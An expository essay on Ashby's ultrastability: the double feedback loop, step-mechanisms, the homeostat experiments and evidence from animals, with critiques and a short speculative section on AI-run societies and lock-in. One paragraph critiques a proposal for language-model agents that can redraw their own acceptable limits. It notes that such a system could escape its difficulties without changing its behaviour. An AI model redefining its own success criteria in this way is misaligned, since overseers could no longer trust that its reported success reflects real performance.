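# Ashby's ultrastability and the double feedback loop

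## What problem was Ashby trying to solve?

W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His best-known idea is ultrastability. An ultrastable system has two feedback loops. The fast loop corrects the system's behaviour from moment to moment, and the slow loop changes how the fast one works whenever some vital quantity drifts too far. Ashby proposed that brains learn in roughly this way, and in 1948 he built a machine, the homeostat, to show that the principle worked outside a brain.

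Ashby developed the theory while holding research posts in English psychiatric hospitals. A first paper, "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium", came out in 1940. The next year he wrote a booklet of nearly 200 pages, "The Origin of Adaptation", which stayed unpublished until the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive put it online in 2021. Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists papers from 1945 to 1947 on stability, trial and error and self-organisation, in journals as different as *Nature* and *Mind*. "Design for a Brain" followed in *Electronic Engineering* in 1948, the same year as the homeostat.

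Ashby's main statement of the theory is his book *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952). He set out the argument first in plain words and then in mathematics, because he distrusted any claim about the mind that he could not put in mathematical form. The revised edition (Ashby, 1960) carried the subtitle "the origin of adaptive behavior", and much of the text was rewritten, according to the publisher's description reproduced on the web page *Books*. In his 1999 notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi finds this edition clear and informative, though wrong in places. For example, Ashby claimed that every isolated deterministic system heads for equilibrium, but Shalizi points out that some chaotic systems wander indefinitely over almost all their possible states. Ashby's definitions do not depend on this claim.

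### The kitten and the fire

Physiologists had shown in many ways that the brain closely resembles a machine, and psychologists had shown that animals behave in ways everyone recognises as purposeful or adaptive. Scientists had trouble reconciling these findings, and some even called them incompatible. Ashby accepted both and asked what sort of machine could behave in this way.

Ashby's recurring example was a kitten that meets an open fire for the first time. Nobody can predict what it will do. It may spit at the fire, dab at it with a paw, crouch and stalk it as if it were a mouse, or walk almost into it. The grown cat sits where the heat is moderate, moves closer when the fire burns low, and jumps away if a hot coal falls out. Something inside the animal has changed for the better. Ashby wanted to know what the change was and why such changes tend to be improvements, which was the harder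 question.

Ashby ruled out in advance any appeal to a vital force peculiar to living matter. He also refused to explain an action by the advantage it would later bring, since behaviour that looks directed at a goal was what he had to explain. He assumed that the animal and its surroundings are determinate, meaning that if they return to the same state, the same behaviour follows. He knew this was false of single atoms, but supposed that the working parts of the nervous system are large enough for it not to matter.

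Ashby thought heredity could not specify the brain's connections in detail. By his figures, a human being has about 50,000 genes and 10 billion nerve cells, so there are far too few genes to specify so many connections. A trainer can also teach the same dog either to salivate at a bell or not to, so the dog's genes cannot have determined which it does. Genes could still set a few general rules, just as the laws of chess stay fixed while the games vary. Ashby set aside reflexes such as coughing because natural selection already accounts for them. In a lecture on the theory, Di Paolo (2006) describes Ashby's subject as adaptation within one lifetime.

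Extra energy does not help either, since a driverless car with a full tank will be wrecked sooner if someone starts it than if it stays parked. The brain needs co-ordination, which is hard to achieve because no single part of the brain can be right or wrong by itself. Ashby gives the example of an engine driver with a hand on the throttle. At a red light, the driver's nerve cells must produce the arm movement that closes the throttle, and at a green light, the movement that opens it. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, the movement that used to close the throttle now opens it, so the correct pairing of lights and movements reverses. The cells themselves cannot recognise lights or trains. So even if a corrector existed, it could not fix the brain's faulty parts one at a time, and the machine has to bring its own parts into the right relation.

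### A vocabulary for cats and clocks

Ashby wanted terms that would fit any machine, living or not. A *variable* is a quantity with a definite numerical value at every instant, such as the temperature of a room or the position of a clock's minute hand. His test was whether a pointer on a dial could show its value. A *system* is a list of variables that an observer has chosen to study. The observer has to choose because any real object has endlessly many variables. Someone timing a pendulum, for example, ignores the number of bacteria on the bob. The *state* of a system is the set of values its variables have at one instant. For a swinging pendulum, two numbers are enough, the angle of the string and the speed at which that angle is changing.

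Those two numbers predict the swing only while the string's length stays the same. Length is a *parameter*, a quantity that stays constant while the system behaves and whose value determines how it behaves. In Ashby's example, a pendulum passing the vertical at 147 degrees per second follows one path if its string is 40 centimetres long and another if it is 60 centimetres long. A system's *field* is the full set of paths it would follow from each of its states while its parameters stay constant. Ashby advised readers who found the word strange to substitute something like "typical way of behaving".

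Pushing the pendulum changes its state, while lengthening its string changes its field. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction, which is easy to miss in an animal because both kinds of change look like the animal doing something different.

*Feedback* exists where two things each affect the other. The kitten's movements alter how much heat reaches its skin, and the heat on its skin alters its movements. Physiologists usually break this circle in their experiments by applying a stimulus and not letting the animal's response influence it. This helps them study a reflex, but it gives a misleading picture of a free animal. Ashby therefore treated animal and environment as a single system and regarded the boundary between them as partly a matter of convenience. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, we can count the arm as part of the mechanic or as part of the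 machinery he is struggling with.

A thermostat is a simple example of *stability*. If it is set to 37 degrees and something pushes the temperature up to 40, the temperature comes back down, and an observer can name limits, say 36 and 40, that it will not cross afterwards. If one component is fitted the wrong way round, the same disturbance may send the temperature climbing until the solder melts. Ashby defines stability formally with respect to a chosen region of states. A path that begins inside the region is stable if it never leaves, and a field is stable in that region if every path in it is stable. A system can therefore be stable with respect to one region and unstable with respect to a narrower one. Stability is also a property of the whole system rather than of any part. Two systems that are stable alone may become unstable when joined, and two unstable ones may form a stable whole.

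Ashby still had to specify which region matters. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Blood pressure and body temperature are *essential variables*, quantities that must stay within limits for the system to survive. Such variables are closely linked, so a rat whose pulse has stopped will soon stop breathing and cool to room temperature. Ashby thought an observer could identify them without any theory of life, by displacing each variable in turn and watching whether the disturbance fades or grows until the animal has turned into something very different. He admitted that the line between essential and inessential variables is blurred, but he needed only a rough order of importance.

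### Adaptation as stability

Ashby used these terms to define "better". He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. In the language of fields, an adapted animal and its surroundings form a system that is stable in the region where every essential variable is within these limits.

The regulation of blood sugar fits exactly. Below about 0.06 per cent glucose the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 per cent other harm begins. When the level falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and appetite rises. When the level climbs too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin and the kidneys excrete the excess glucose. The cat by the fire regulates its skin temperature in a similar way, but does so by moving around the room. The kitten fails to do this, since it may burn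 itself or sit too far away and stay cold.

Ashby distinguished two meanings of "adaptation." A person who begins to shiver in the cold is adapting by using a mechanism already in place, but the species also adapted, long before, when it acquired that mechanism. Learning involves both kinds of change within one life. A kitten has yet to acquire the arrangement that a cat uses when it edges away from a fierce blaze. Ashby therefore restated his problem by asking what sort of thermostat, assembled at random, could rearrange its own parts until it held the temperature steady.

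A system's stability depends on its field, which changes only when a parameter changes. So if the kitten's way of behaving has gone from unstable to stable without anyone adjusting it, parameters inside the kitten must have changed. Ashby uses the slow second loop to explain why those parameters end up at suitable values.

Ashby's definition of adaptation is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry* admires his work but calls his definition "more than a little Pickwickian", meaning that it uses a familiar word in a private sense. The same review notes that his approach does not suit the growth of bodily form, because an embryo gets its shape right the first time rather than by trial and error. Ashby himself left out behaviour that serves the survival of the species, so his account does not cover a parent's sacrifice for its young.

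Curiosity also fits the definition badly. Ashby argued that even civilised life bears the definition out, and went through a motor car part by part to show how springs and brakes limit the stress on the passengers' bones. This explains why the car has brakes better than it explains why anyone made the journey, since someone concerned only with protecting their bones might have stayed at home. Ashby saw the difficulty and raised the case of Archimedes, whom a Roman soldier killed at Syracuse. He wrote that the question of whether the soldier was better adapted was "not easily answered", and that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. That limit is fair for a theory about animals such as kittens, but it means the theory does little to explain why people do geometry.

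Ashby's scheme leaves out reflection on aims. The species determines which variables are essential and what their limits are, and the animal does not choose them. A cat can find a better place to sit, but nothing in the definition corresponds to its asking whether warmth is worth having. *Unity, Plasticity, Catastrophe*, a history of the period, describes a related objection from critics of cybernetics, who held that attributing living purpose to technical objects distorted what is distinctive about organisms. Its example is *Machine and Organism*, a lecture that Georges Canguilhem gave in 1947.

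### From animals to an order run by AI

Because the definitions do not refer to nerves or flesh, Geoghegan and Pangaro (2008) argue in *Design for a self-regenerating organization* that Ashby's scheme applies to human organisations. On this reading, a society has quantities that it must keep within limits, such as the food supply. Its laws and offices behave much like parameters, since they shape daily life but mostly stay the same as it goes on.

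An *AI-run order* is a society whose main institutions AI systems operate and revise. *Lock-in* is an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change, and some researchers argue that advanced AI could make it feasible. Ashby's account of stability suggests that a locked-in society could still change a great deal, rather than keeping the same rulers and laws for centuries. A good thermostat holds the temperature steady because its other parts respond vigorously, and Ashby regarded this activity as important only so far as it kept the essential variables constant. A society built on the same plan might replace its laws, economy and forms of government many times, and keep whatever replacements held the essential variables within their limits.

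"Fixed" here means that the list of essential variables and their limits stay the same, though the values can vary within those limits, as body temperature does. If a system can change its methods while the limits stay the same, could an AI-run order change its institutions deeply and still keep the same essential variables and limits permanently?

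## How does the double feedback loop work?

The *first loop* is the feedback between the kitten's movements and the heat on its skin, and it runs all the time. If the parameters that determine the kitten's response to heat have the wrong values, this loop moves the kitten towards the flames, raising its skin temperature, which is an essential variable.

Ashby proposed that the climb itself changes the parameters. When the temperature reaches the *trigger limit* (Ashby called it a "critical state"), which is short of serious injury, one or more parameters jump to new values. The parts that jump are *step-mechanisms*. Each one stays constant until something triggers a sudden change, then stays constant again. For example, an electric fuse's resistance stays low until the current reaches a certain level, then becomes very high. Similarly, a strand of rubber pulls in proportion to its length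 until it snaps, then doesn't pull at all.

A *setting* is one complete combination of the parameter values that can change in this way. A jump produces a new setting, which produces a new field, so the kitten now responds to heat differently. If the new response also takes its skin temperature to the trigger limit, the parameters jump again; otherwise, the setting stays. This intermittent path from the essential variables back to the parameters is the *second loop*.

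According to Ashby's principle of ultrastability, an ultrastable system rejects fields that lead it to a critical state and retains those that do not. The word "rejects" is figurative. A bad setting drives the system to the point where settings change, so it is replaced without any part of the system comparing or judging settings. Ashby likened this to natural selection, in which unfit organisms disappear because they die and so cannot breed.

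The trigger limit has to lie inside the *survival limit*, the value beyond which the system perishes. If a kitten's parameters changed only at a fatal temperature, the change would come too late to help it. The system also needs many settings to try, but a few parts can provide them. Ten step-mechanisms with two values each give 1,024 settings, and twenty give over a million. Ashby calculated that thirty-five would supply a man with ten new fields a second, day and night, for seventy years.

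To explain why parts should jump just when things are going badly, Ashby pointed out that almost any machine breaks if its variables go far enough from their usual values, and that a break is a sudden change from one constant condition to another. He thought delicate nervous tissue might well contain many changes of this sort, but acknowledged in 1952 that he had almost no direct evidence that it did.

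### Four fields in two variables

Ashby illustrated the process with a system of two variables, A and B, whose values can be plotted as a point on a map. A closed boundary of trigger limits surrounds one region of the map, and the current field determines the point's path.

The point starts at X, inside the region. Under field I its path runs outwards and meets the boundary at Y, where a step-mechanism jumps and field II replaces field I. The path from Y under field II also leads to the boundary, which the point meets at Z, and another jump brings in field III. Field III contains a stable resting place, but the path from Z leads further out of the region instead of to that resting place, so another step-mechanism jumps. Under field IV the path from Z leads inwards to a resting place, where the point stops. Because the point no longer meets the boundary, there are no more jumps and field IV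 remains.

If the point had been near its resting place when Field III appeared, it would have settled there and the setting would have stayed. Whether a setting lasts therefore depends partly on where the system is when the setting begins. A poor setting can also last by chance. Even if only one path in a field stays inside the region, nothing triggers a change while the point is on that path.

Ashby knew that this undercut his simple statement that the process selects stable fields. For each field, he considered what fraction of the paths that enter the region across its boundary stay inside. This fraction is zero for fields I and II, about a half for field III and one for field IV. If the point is equally likely to enter anywhere along the boundary, a field's chance of persisting is proportional to this fraction. If fields with a fraction of one and fields with a fraction of a half turn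 up equally often, two-thirds of those that persist will have a fraction of one.

Ashby also added small random disturbances, which affect every real system. If a field's resting place is close to the boundary, a slight push is enough to cause a jump that replaces the field. If the resting place is near the centre, the field survives the same push. Ashby concluded that "roughing it" tends to replace the freakish fields with ones that keep the system well away from its limits. This tendency appears over many disturbances and doesn't guarantee that a system has such a field at any given moment.

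### The rule in symbols

Let x be an essential variable and p a parameter. The first loop is the equation

dx/dt = f(x, p)

which gives the rate at which x changes when the parameter has the value p. The second loop is a rule about p. While x lies between its two trigger limits, p keeps its value. When x reaches either limit, a new value replaces p, drawn from a fixed range of possible values without regard to the old one. Ashby's version has many variables and many parameters, but the same structure. He knew of no way to solve such equations with a single formula, because of the jumps, though anyone can compute the behaviour step by step.

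The simplest case has one variable and one parameter, with dx/dt = ax. If a is negative, x shrinks towards zero after any push. If a is positive, x grows. Let the trigger limits be +1 and −1, let x start at 0.1, and let a be −0.5, so that x halves about every 1.4 units of time. Suppose something in the environment changes a to +0.5 while x is still 0.1. Then x equals 0.1 multiplied by e^(0.5t), and it reaches 1 when e^(0.5t) equals 10, after about 4.6 units of time. The second loop does nothing until then, even though the fault has been present since a changed.

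At the limit, a new value of *a* replaces the old one. Suppose the new value is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1, like the parameters in Ashby's equations for the homeostat. Half the possible values are negative and therefore stable, so the first draw succeeds half the time. The second draw is the first success a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. The average number of draws is 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2. In general, the average is one divided by the chance that a single draw succeeds. But in about one search in a thousand, the first ten draws all fail.

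The calculation assumes that each trial lasts long enough for a good value to bring x back within the limit. When a new value is drawn, x is still at the limit, and only its later behaviour shows whether it is returning. Suppose each trial lasts one unit of time. A bad draw of +0.5 carries x from 1 to about 1.65. If the next draw is −0.2, x starts to fall but has only reached 1.35 by the end of the trial. Because x is still outside the limit, the second loop discards a good value.

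Ashby recognised that the second loop must allow enough time to see whether a new setting works, but not so much that a bad setting does damage. His homeostat could change its settings only about once every two or three seconds. *Mortal Computation* (2023), a paper on computing modelled on living things, describes the same arrangement, in which the machine picks another random set of values if the variable is still out of range after a settling time. To work, the second loop therefore needs a trial period as well as a trigger limit, and a designer or natural selection has to get that period roughly right.

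### Trial and error

Psychologists already had a name for behaviour of this kind. Ashby wrote down what he took "trial and error" to mean, in five rules:

1. The organism makes trials only when something dissatisfies or irritates it.
2. Each trial lasts for a finite time.
3. The trials continue for as long as the irritation does.
4. Each new trial is merely different from the one before, neither specially related to it nor better.
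5. The process stops at the first trial that relieves the irritation.

In terms of the two loops, irritation means that an essential variable has reached a trigger limit. Ashby used the first rule to work out where these limits lie. If parameters change only when something has driven the organism out of its normal state, and the organism survives, the limits must lie between the normal values and the fatal ones.

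Ashby's first living example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the biologist H. S. Jennings had studied. When Jennings released a cloud of carmine particles into the water, the animal at first carried on as usual, then bent to one side. If the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of the tiny hairs that draw in water, and if that failed, it contracted into its tube. When it came out and met more carmine, it contracted at once instead of repeating the whole series. Finally, it broke loose and swam away.

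Ashby thought this closely resembled an ultrastable system, and it does fit most of the rules, though it fits the fourth less well. By Jennings's account, the animal usually went through its reactions in the same order, from a slight bend to abandoning its home, whereas a blind search would be as likely to start with the drastic measure. But a system can select good settings without following the fourth rule, as long as its trials eventually include a setting that relieves the irritation. The rule describes the minimum a system needs, and a system with a better order of trials would still be using a second loop.

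### The automatic pilot

Ashby compared an ultrastable system with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aircraft level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that make it roll. If a mechanic connects the automatic pilot properly, a roll to the right makes the ailerons move so that the aircraft rolls back to the left. The aircraft can then fly through rough air, rolling often but always returning to level.

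Suppose that the mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse. When the aircraft rolls slightly to the right, an ordinary automatic pilot increases the roll and never stops doing so. An ultrastable pilot with the same reversed connection also makes the roll worse, but only until the roll reaches the trigger limit. Its step-mechanisms then change until they reach a value at which the pilot levels the aircraft. From then on, it corrects ordinary gusts as a properly connected pilot would.

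The two faults need different remedies. A gust pushes a variable, and the first loop corrects it. Reversed wiring causes a lasting change in a parameter, so the first loop makes matters worse until the second loop alters that parameter. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, restates Ashby's view that many organisms face both frequent small impulses to their variables and occasional lasting changes to their parameters. Where only the small impulses occur, a second loop is of no use.

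Ashby overstated the case when he claimed that one could "safely" join an ultrastable autopilot to the ailerons at random. The safety depends on how far the aircraft can roll and still recover, because it must roll to the trigger limit before anything improves, and each failed trial may roll it further. His related point about design is sounder. To make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable, a designer must adjust at least a thousand parameters correctly. For an ultrastable system, Ashby counted about six things to specify, including which variables are essential, that there are step-mechanisms, and how the trigger limits relate to the survival limits. The designer doesn't have to work out the right setting, but gives up control over which setting the system ends up with.

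### From fields to two feedbacks

In the 1952 book, Ashby defined an ultrastable system in terms of step-functions and fields, without mentioning a second feedback loop. Under this definition, the critical states can lie anywhere. He placed them around the normal range of the essential variables only in the following chapter, when he turned to living things. Strictly, a "step-function" is a way of behaving, so anything that acts on the rest of the system by staying constant and then jumping counts as one, even if it is a group of parts.

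In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby promised a "new and altogether simpler account" of the principle. By the 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain*, he had adopted the description most people now use, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces. An environment and a "reacting part" affect each other through a primary feedback. A second feedback, "working intermittently and at a much slower order of speed", runs from the environment through certain continuous variables to the step-mechanisms. The step-mechanisms change value when, and only when, those variables pass outside given limits, and their values determine how the reacting part responds to the environment.

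Both versions describe the same machine. The description in terms of fields makes it clear that the process stops because the system has reached a way of behaving that no longer leads to a trigger limit. The description in terms of two feedbacks makes the design easier to recognise in a real animal or organisation, because one can look for a path from the essential variables to whatever determines the system's responses. The second loop is "slower", in the later wording, because long stretches normally pass between jumps of a step-mechanism, during which the first loop runs many times. The jump itself may be instantaneous.

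### Common misreadings

An ultrastable system need not contain a random process, even though its settings are described as random. For the homeostat, Ashby took values from a printed table of random numbers and wired them in. After that, the positions of the magnets and switches at one moment determined everything that followed, so the machine would repeat the same search if restarted from exactly the same state. *Blind search* means only that the order of the settings is unrelated to their chance of success.

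The rule governing the complete system, including its step-mechanisms, stays the same, but someone who watches the variables and cannot see the step-mechanisms will see behaviour change for no apparent reason. Ashby thought this could reconcile biologists who held that organisms are strictly determinate with those who held that they change spontaneously, because the first group was describing the whole system and the second its visible part. Shalizi's notebook, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, notes the same idea in a 1947 paper, where a system's organisation can appear to change if some of its variables are step-functions of the others.

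The second loop does not restore the old setting once the trouble is over. In the one-variable case, let a = ep, where e belongs to the environment and is either +1 or −1, and p belongs to the machine. At first e is +1 and p is −0.5. Then e flips to −1, a becomes +0.5, and after some search the machine arrives at p = +0.3. This makes a equal to −0.3, which is stable. If e now flips back to +1, p stays at +0.3, so a becomes +0.3, x grows again, and a new search begins. The old value of −0.5 would have worked, but the machine kept no record of it.

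When a new setting happens to work under both conditions, it stays after the disturbance has gone. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (Li, 2025), which uses ultrastability as a model for computer memory, treats this persistence as a form of memory. However, a single hard push can carry x to the trigger limit even when a is negative and x would have come back unaided. The jump still follows, replacing a sound setting with whatever setting comes next.

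Ashby chose the word "ultrastable" because the stability is "of an order higher": if the field is unstable, the system changes the field until it is stable. The name misleads people into thinking that the system is also exceptionally steady, but it keeps the first adequate setting it finds and doesn't look for a better one. In the one-variable case, a value of −0.9 brings x down to a tenth of its size in under 3 units of time, while a value of −0.01 takes about 230. The second loop keeps either value, because neither leads to a limit. A well-designed ordinary thermostat may therefore hold its temperature far more closely than an ultrastable one that has settled on a weak setting.

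*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper on AI agents, misreads Ashby's second loop. It attributes to him a slow outer loop that redraws the "viability region", the set of acceptable states, when a system keeps leaving it. In Ashby's design, the second loop changes the system's parameters but not these limits. He did discuss how a system's goal might change, but through some other influence. Wang and colleagues want agents built on language models to be able to revise a goal that proves unworkable, which may be a sensible aim. But a system that can redraw its own limits can end its difficulties without changing its behaviour, which Ashby's design does not allow.

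### Continuous adjustment

Engineers also make machines that alter their own parameters through continuous *adaptive control*, in which the controller adjusts the parameters a little at a time as errors occur, without waiting for a variable to reach a limit. In the one-variable case, dx/dt = epx still holds, but p changes continuously according to dp/dt = −x². Any error, in either direction, lowers p.

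Suppose e is +1 and a fault has left p at +0.5, with x at 0.1. At first x grows, but p is already falling. Under this rule x² + p² stays constant, so x peaks at about 0.51, when p passes through zero, and then shrinks toward zero as p settles near −0.51. The continuous rule therefore corrects the fault with x rising only slightly past half the trigger limit, whereas an ultrastable machine would have let x reach 1 before trying new values of p at random.

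When the environment reverses, as in the case of the ailerons, e becomes −1 while p is −0.5. The rule still pushes p downwards, which is now the wrong direction. By the time x reaches 1, p has gone from −0.5 to about −1.1, and the growth rate of x relative to its size has more than doubled. The rule depends on an assumption about which way to adjust p, and the reversal makes that assumption false. Blind search doesn't depend on such an assumption, so it is just as likely to find a good value after the reversal as before. A designer could give the continuous controller a way to test which direction helps, but would have to foresee the need for it.

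Letting small errors trigger the jumps would make them start earlier, but Li argues that the system would then "chatter", changing its structure at every fluctuation and never settling. He proposes that the slow loop act only on a large and persistent signal, and he reads the homeostat as an early example of this. His argument is convincing for jumps, since each one may discard a setting that was working. It is weaker against small continuous changes, which settled smoothly in the example above.

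Noise also causes problems for continuous rules. If small disturbances never cease, x never stays at zero, and under the rule dp/dt = −x² the parameter keeps falling for as long as the machine runs. Engineers often prevent such drift by switching the adjustment off while the error is small, which gives the controller something like a trigger limit. Conversely, a design with trigger limits need not use step-functions. Di Paolo treats them as only one possible form of the second loop, and describes artificial neurons whose connections become changeable when their activity is too high or too low.

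Ashby claimed that step-mechanisms were necessary. He imagined a pharmacologist who finds that a drug slows a frog's heart at every test on one day and quickens it at every test the next morning. Something must have changed overnight, and because the results were regular within each set of tests, it must have stayed constant during each set. It therefore behaved as a step. This reasoning works for behaviour that is regular, changes, and is then regular again, but it doesn't cover a skill that improves a little with every attempt. Ashby accepted that the jump need not be instantaneous. He plotted the same smooth curve twice, and it looked like a step when the plot covered an interval twenty times as long.

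## What did the homeostat show, and what has been shown since?

Ashby built the homeostat as an independent check on his reasoning. If his argument about fields and trigger limits was sound, a machine that met the definition of an ultrastable system should recover from a reversed connection without instructions. In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, Battle dates the homeostat's completion to March 1948 and quotes a writer of 1955 who thought it the "most remarkable and inexplicable machine" yet built, although it is fairly easy to explain.

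### Four magnets

The homeostat has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit's variable is the angle of its magnet from the central position. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picks up a voltage that depends on this angle. A valve converts the voltage into a current roughly proportional to the angle. The current flows through coils in all four units, including the one it came from, and the coils push the magnets one way or the other.

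On its way to a coil, each current passes through a switch that sets its direction and a dial that sets its strength. There are sixteen connections, and so thirty-two parameters. Over longer timescales, the general equation that Battle gives for the machine makes the motion of the first magnet

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

where x₁ to x₄ are the four angles and a₁₂, for example, is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. The other magnets have equations of the same form, so this is dx/dt = ax extended to four variables. With some combinations of the sixteen numbers, the magnets return to the centre and resist any attempt to push them away. With others, they run away from it faster and faster. No single number is right or wrong by itself, which is the engine driver's difficulty again.

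The parts described so far form only the first loop. The second loop consists of four stepping switches, one for each unit, with 25 positions each. Each position gives the unit's connections different values, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. Together, the four switches have 390,625 possible settings. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, the unit's current becomes strong enough to close a relay. The switch then moves to a new position at regular intervals until the magnet comes back.

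A magnet that runs away ends up against its stop unharmed, so the homeostat has trigger limits but no survival limit. It can show that a search succeeds, but not that a search would succeed in time to save an animal.

### Reversed connections

In the simplest test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself so that it followed the equation dx/dt = epx, where the operator's switch set e and the stepping switch set p. The unit began with a suitable value of p, and when the operator pushed the magnet aside, it returned. Then the operator reversed the connection. The magnet moved away until it passed the trigger limit, the stepping switch moved, and the first new value happened to work. When the operator reversed the connection again, three values failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. If about half the positions were suitable, one search in eight would begin with three failures, so this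 result was not unusual.

With two units, the operator controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and a stepping switch controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first, pushing magnet 2 upwards on the recording made magnet 1 go up too. When the operator reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, both magnets became unstable, and the switch found a stable value at its first step. Pushing magnet 2 upwards now made magnet 1 go down. The switch had reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, although nothing in the machine recorded which connection the operator had changed. After the operator made another reversal, the switch took three steps to find a stable value.

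When a push travels round a ring of units, it comes back as an opposing push if an odd number of connections reverse its direction, and as a reinforcing push if the number is even. Ashby also tried a ring of three. Unit 3 always moved unit 1 the opposite way, while the other two connections passed movements on unchanged, so there was one reversal and the ring was stable. When he reversed the connection from 2 to 3 by hand, there were two reversals, and the magnets moved further and further from their central positions. The stepping switch then searched until it reversed the connection from 1 to 2, which brought the number of reversals to three and made the ring stable again.

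For a more demanding test, Ashby introduced complications he had not thought of when he designed the machine. In one, he joined the magnets of two units with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. This made a stable system of three units unstable. The stepping switches then moved until the magnets settled with the fibre still in place. When the operator gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again.

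The new setting depended on the fibre because the second loop selects whatever works under existing conditions, including ones nobody would think to list. An adapted system can therefore come to depend on something that began as an obstruction. If societies adapt in this way, removing an old constraint could disturb them as much as imposing a new one.

The recordings show that a search with no information about a fault can repair it. They do not give a success rate, because Ashby printed single examples, some of which he called typical, and did not say how many runs he had made. In these tests the machine only had to recover its balance, though Ashby later trained it by "punishing" its wrong responses.

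### Rats and monkeys

The homeostat was built to fit the definition of ultrastability, so it could not show that animals are ultrastable too. For evidence about animals, Ashby turned to published experiments, beginning with Jennings's work on the pond animal *Stentor*. Jennings had concluded that an injury makes an animal change its behaviour, that none of the first ten changes need be an improvement, and that the changes continue until one of them brings relief, "provided such a condition exists". Ashby thought Jennings had grasped the essential fact that aimless change can produce adaptation if something rejects the bad results. Jennings had no physical explanation for why the rejection should happen, and Ashby's trigger limits supplied one.

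O. H. Mowrer had put a rat in a box with an electrified metal grill for a floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. The rat jumped, ran, squealed, bit the grill and thrashed about until it eventually pressed the pedal. After the tenth trial, it usually went straight to the pedal when the shock began. Ashby traced a loop from the rat's skin to its brain, then to its muscles, the pedal, the voltage and back to its skin. On his account, strong excitation keeps changing the step-mechanisms in the brain until the brain responds to a shock with the movement that ends it.

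The thrashing fits this account well, but the ten trials are harder to explain. If the search stops at the first success, the rat should have finished learning when it first pressed the pedal. Ashby's theory could still explain the later trials, because a setting can succeed from one starting position and fail from another, so the early successes may have come from settings that later failed and were replaced. But the record would look the same if the rat gradually became more likely to repeat whatever it did just before the shock stopped.

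Ashby's most striking examples came from surgery on monkeys. Marina detached two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball and reattached them crosswise, so that the muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together. Sperry crossed the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm. The arm's movements were grossly uncoordinated at first, then improved until the animal moved about almost normally.

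These operations are much like reversing a connection on the homeostat. Ashby pointed out that, to the cerebral cortex, the muscles and bones of the arm are part of the environment. Crossing the nerves sets the cortex the same problem as rebuilding a food box so that the monkey has to push a lever instead of pulling it, and one process could deal with both. But he had to assume that uncoordinated eyes and clumsy movement excite the brain strongly enough to reach a trigger limit, though neither threatens a monkey's life as directly as falling blood pressure does. Marina's result shows that the brain compensated, but not how, since Ashby's account of it describes no period of failed attempts. Sperry's monkey did go through a bad period, but it improved gradually, as it would under continuous adjustment.

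Ashby also asked whether natural selection could have produced ultrastable animals. He imagined an organism with a fixed set of reactions, in which a mutation creates one step-mechanism that jumps when the organism is in distress. Although a blind change is generally a poor remedy, this one occurs only when the existing reactions are already failing, so it may improve the organism's chances slightly. A second mutation can add to the first. Ashby claimed only that ultrastability could have evolved this way.

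### Must organisms be ultrastable?

Ashby claimed much more about the mechanism itself. He complained that other theorists usually left open whether a different theory might fit the facts equally well, and he set out to deduce what an adaptive nervous system must contain. He concluded that "the organism must be ultrastable".

A frog's heart responded regularly to a drug, but the response reversed overnight. Ashby inferred that something must have acted as a step-mechanism, and he considered two alternative explanations. Chance events at the atomic scale might explain the reversal, but would leave the regular responses before and after it unexplained. Several variables might instead have produced the reversal jointly, with none being a step-mechanism by itself. Ashby replied that such a group is a step-mechanism if it acts as one on the rest of the system.

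Any organism with more than a few step-mechanisms is then ultrastable by the 1952 definition. Ashby added his rules of trial and error to set the trigger limits short of the fatal values.

The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks. The 1952 definition leaves the trigger limits unspecified, so an organism can satisfy it without being good at adapting. The frog's heart reversed its response to the drug, but nothing suggests that the frog was any better off. The theory is interesting because of the search that rejects harmful settings, but Ashby obtained both the search and its blindness by assuming that organisms proceed by trial and error.

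Many other processes would also produce a switch from one regular way of behaving to another. An animal might work through an inherited list of responses, return to something that had succeeded before, or copy its mother. The argument establishes only that something changes and then holds, which is true in all of these cases. To test whether the change was blind, someone would have to record the failed attempts and check whether their order was related to their chance of success.

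Some later writers define ultrastability more broadly than Ashby did. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) uses it as a framework for memory in fungi, and describes an ultrastable system as one that can modify the conditions under which it reacts. It keeps the idea that a system reorganises when an essential variable crosses a threshold. The broader definition makes ultrastability easier to find in nature, but a fungus could meet it without selecting anything at random.

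Ashby had almost no direct evidence of step-mechanisms in living tissue, but he pointed out that, as far as he knew, nobody had searched for them systematically. One candidate was the tips of nerve fibres, which Speidel had watched creep about like amoebae in a living tadpole's tail. This movement might allow them to make or break contact with other cells. Another was the closed circuit, which Lorente de Nó had found to be common among nerve cells. Activity in such a circuit tends either to die away or to rise to its maximum, so the circuit as a whole has two lasting states and jumps between them. Ashby also argued from the delicacy of nervous tissue, but he conceded that this argument was largely a play on words.

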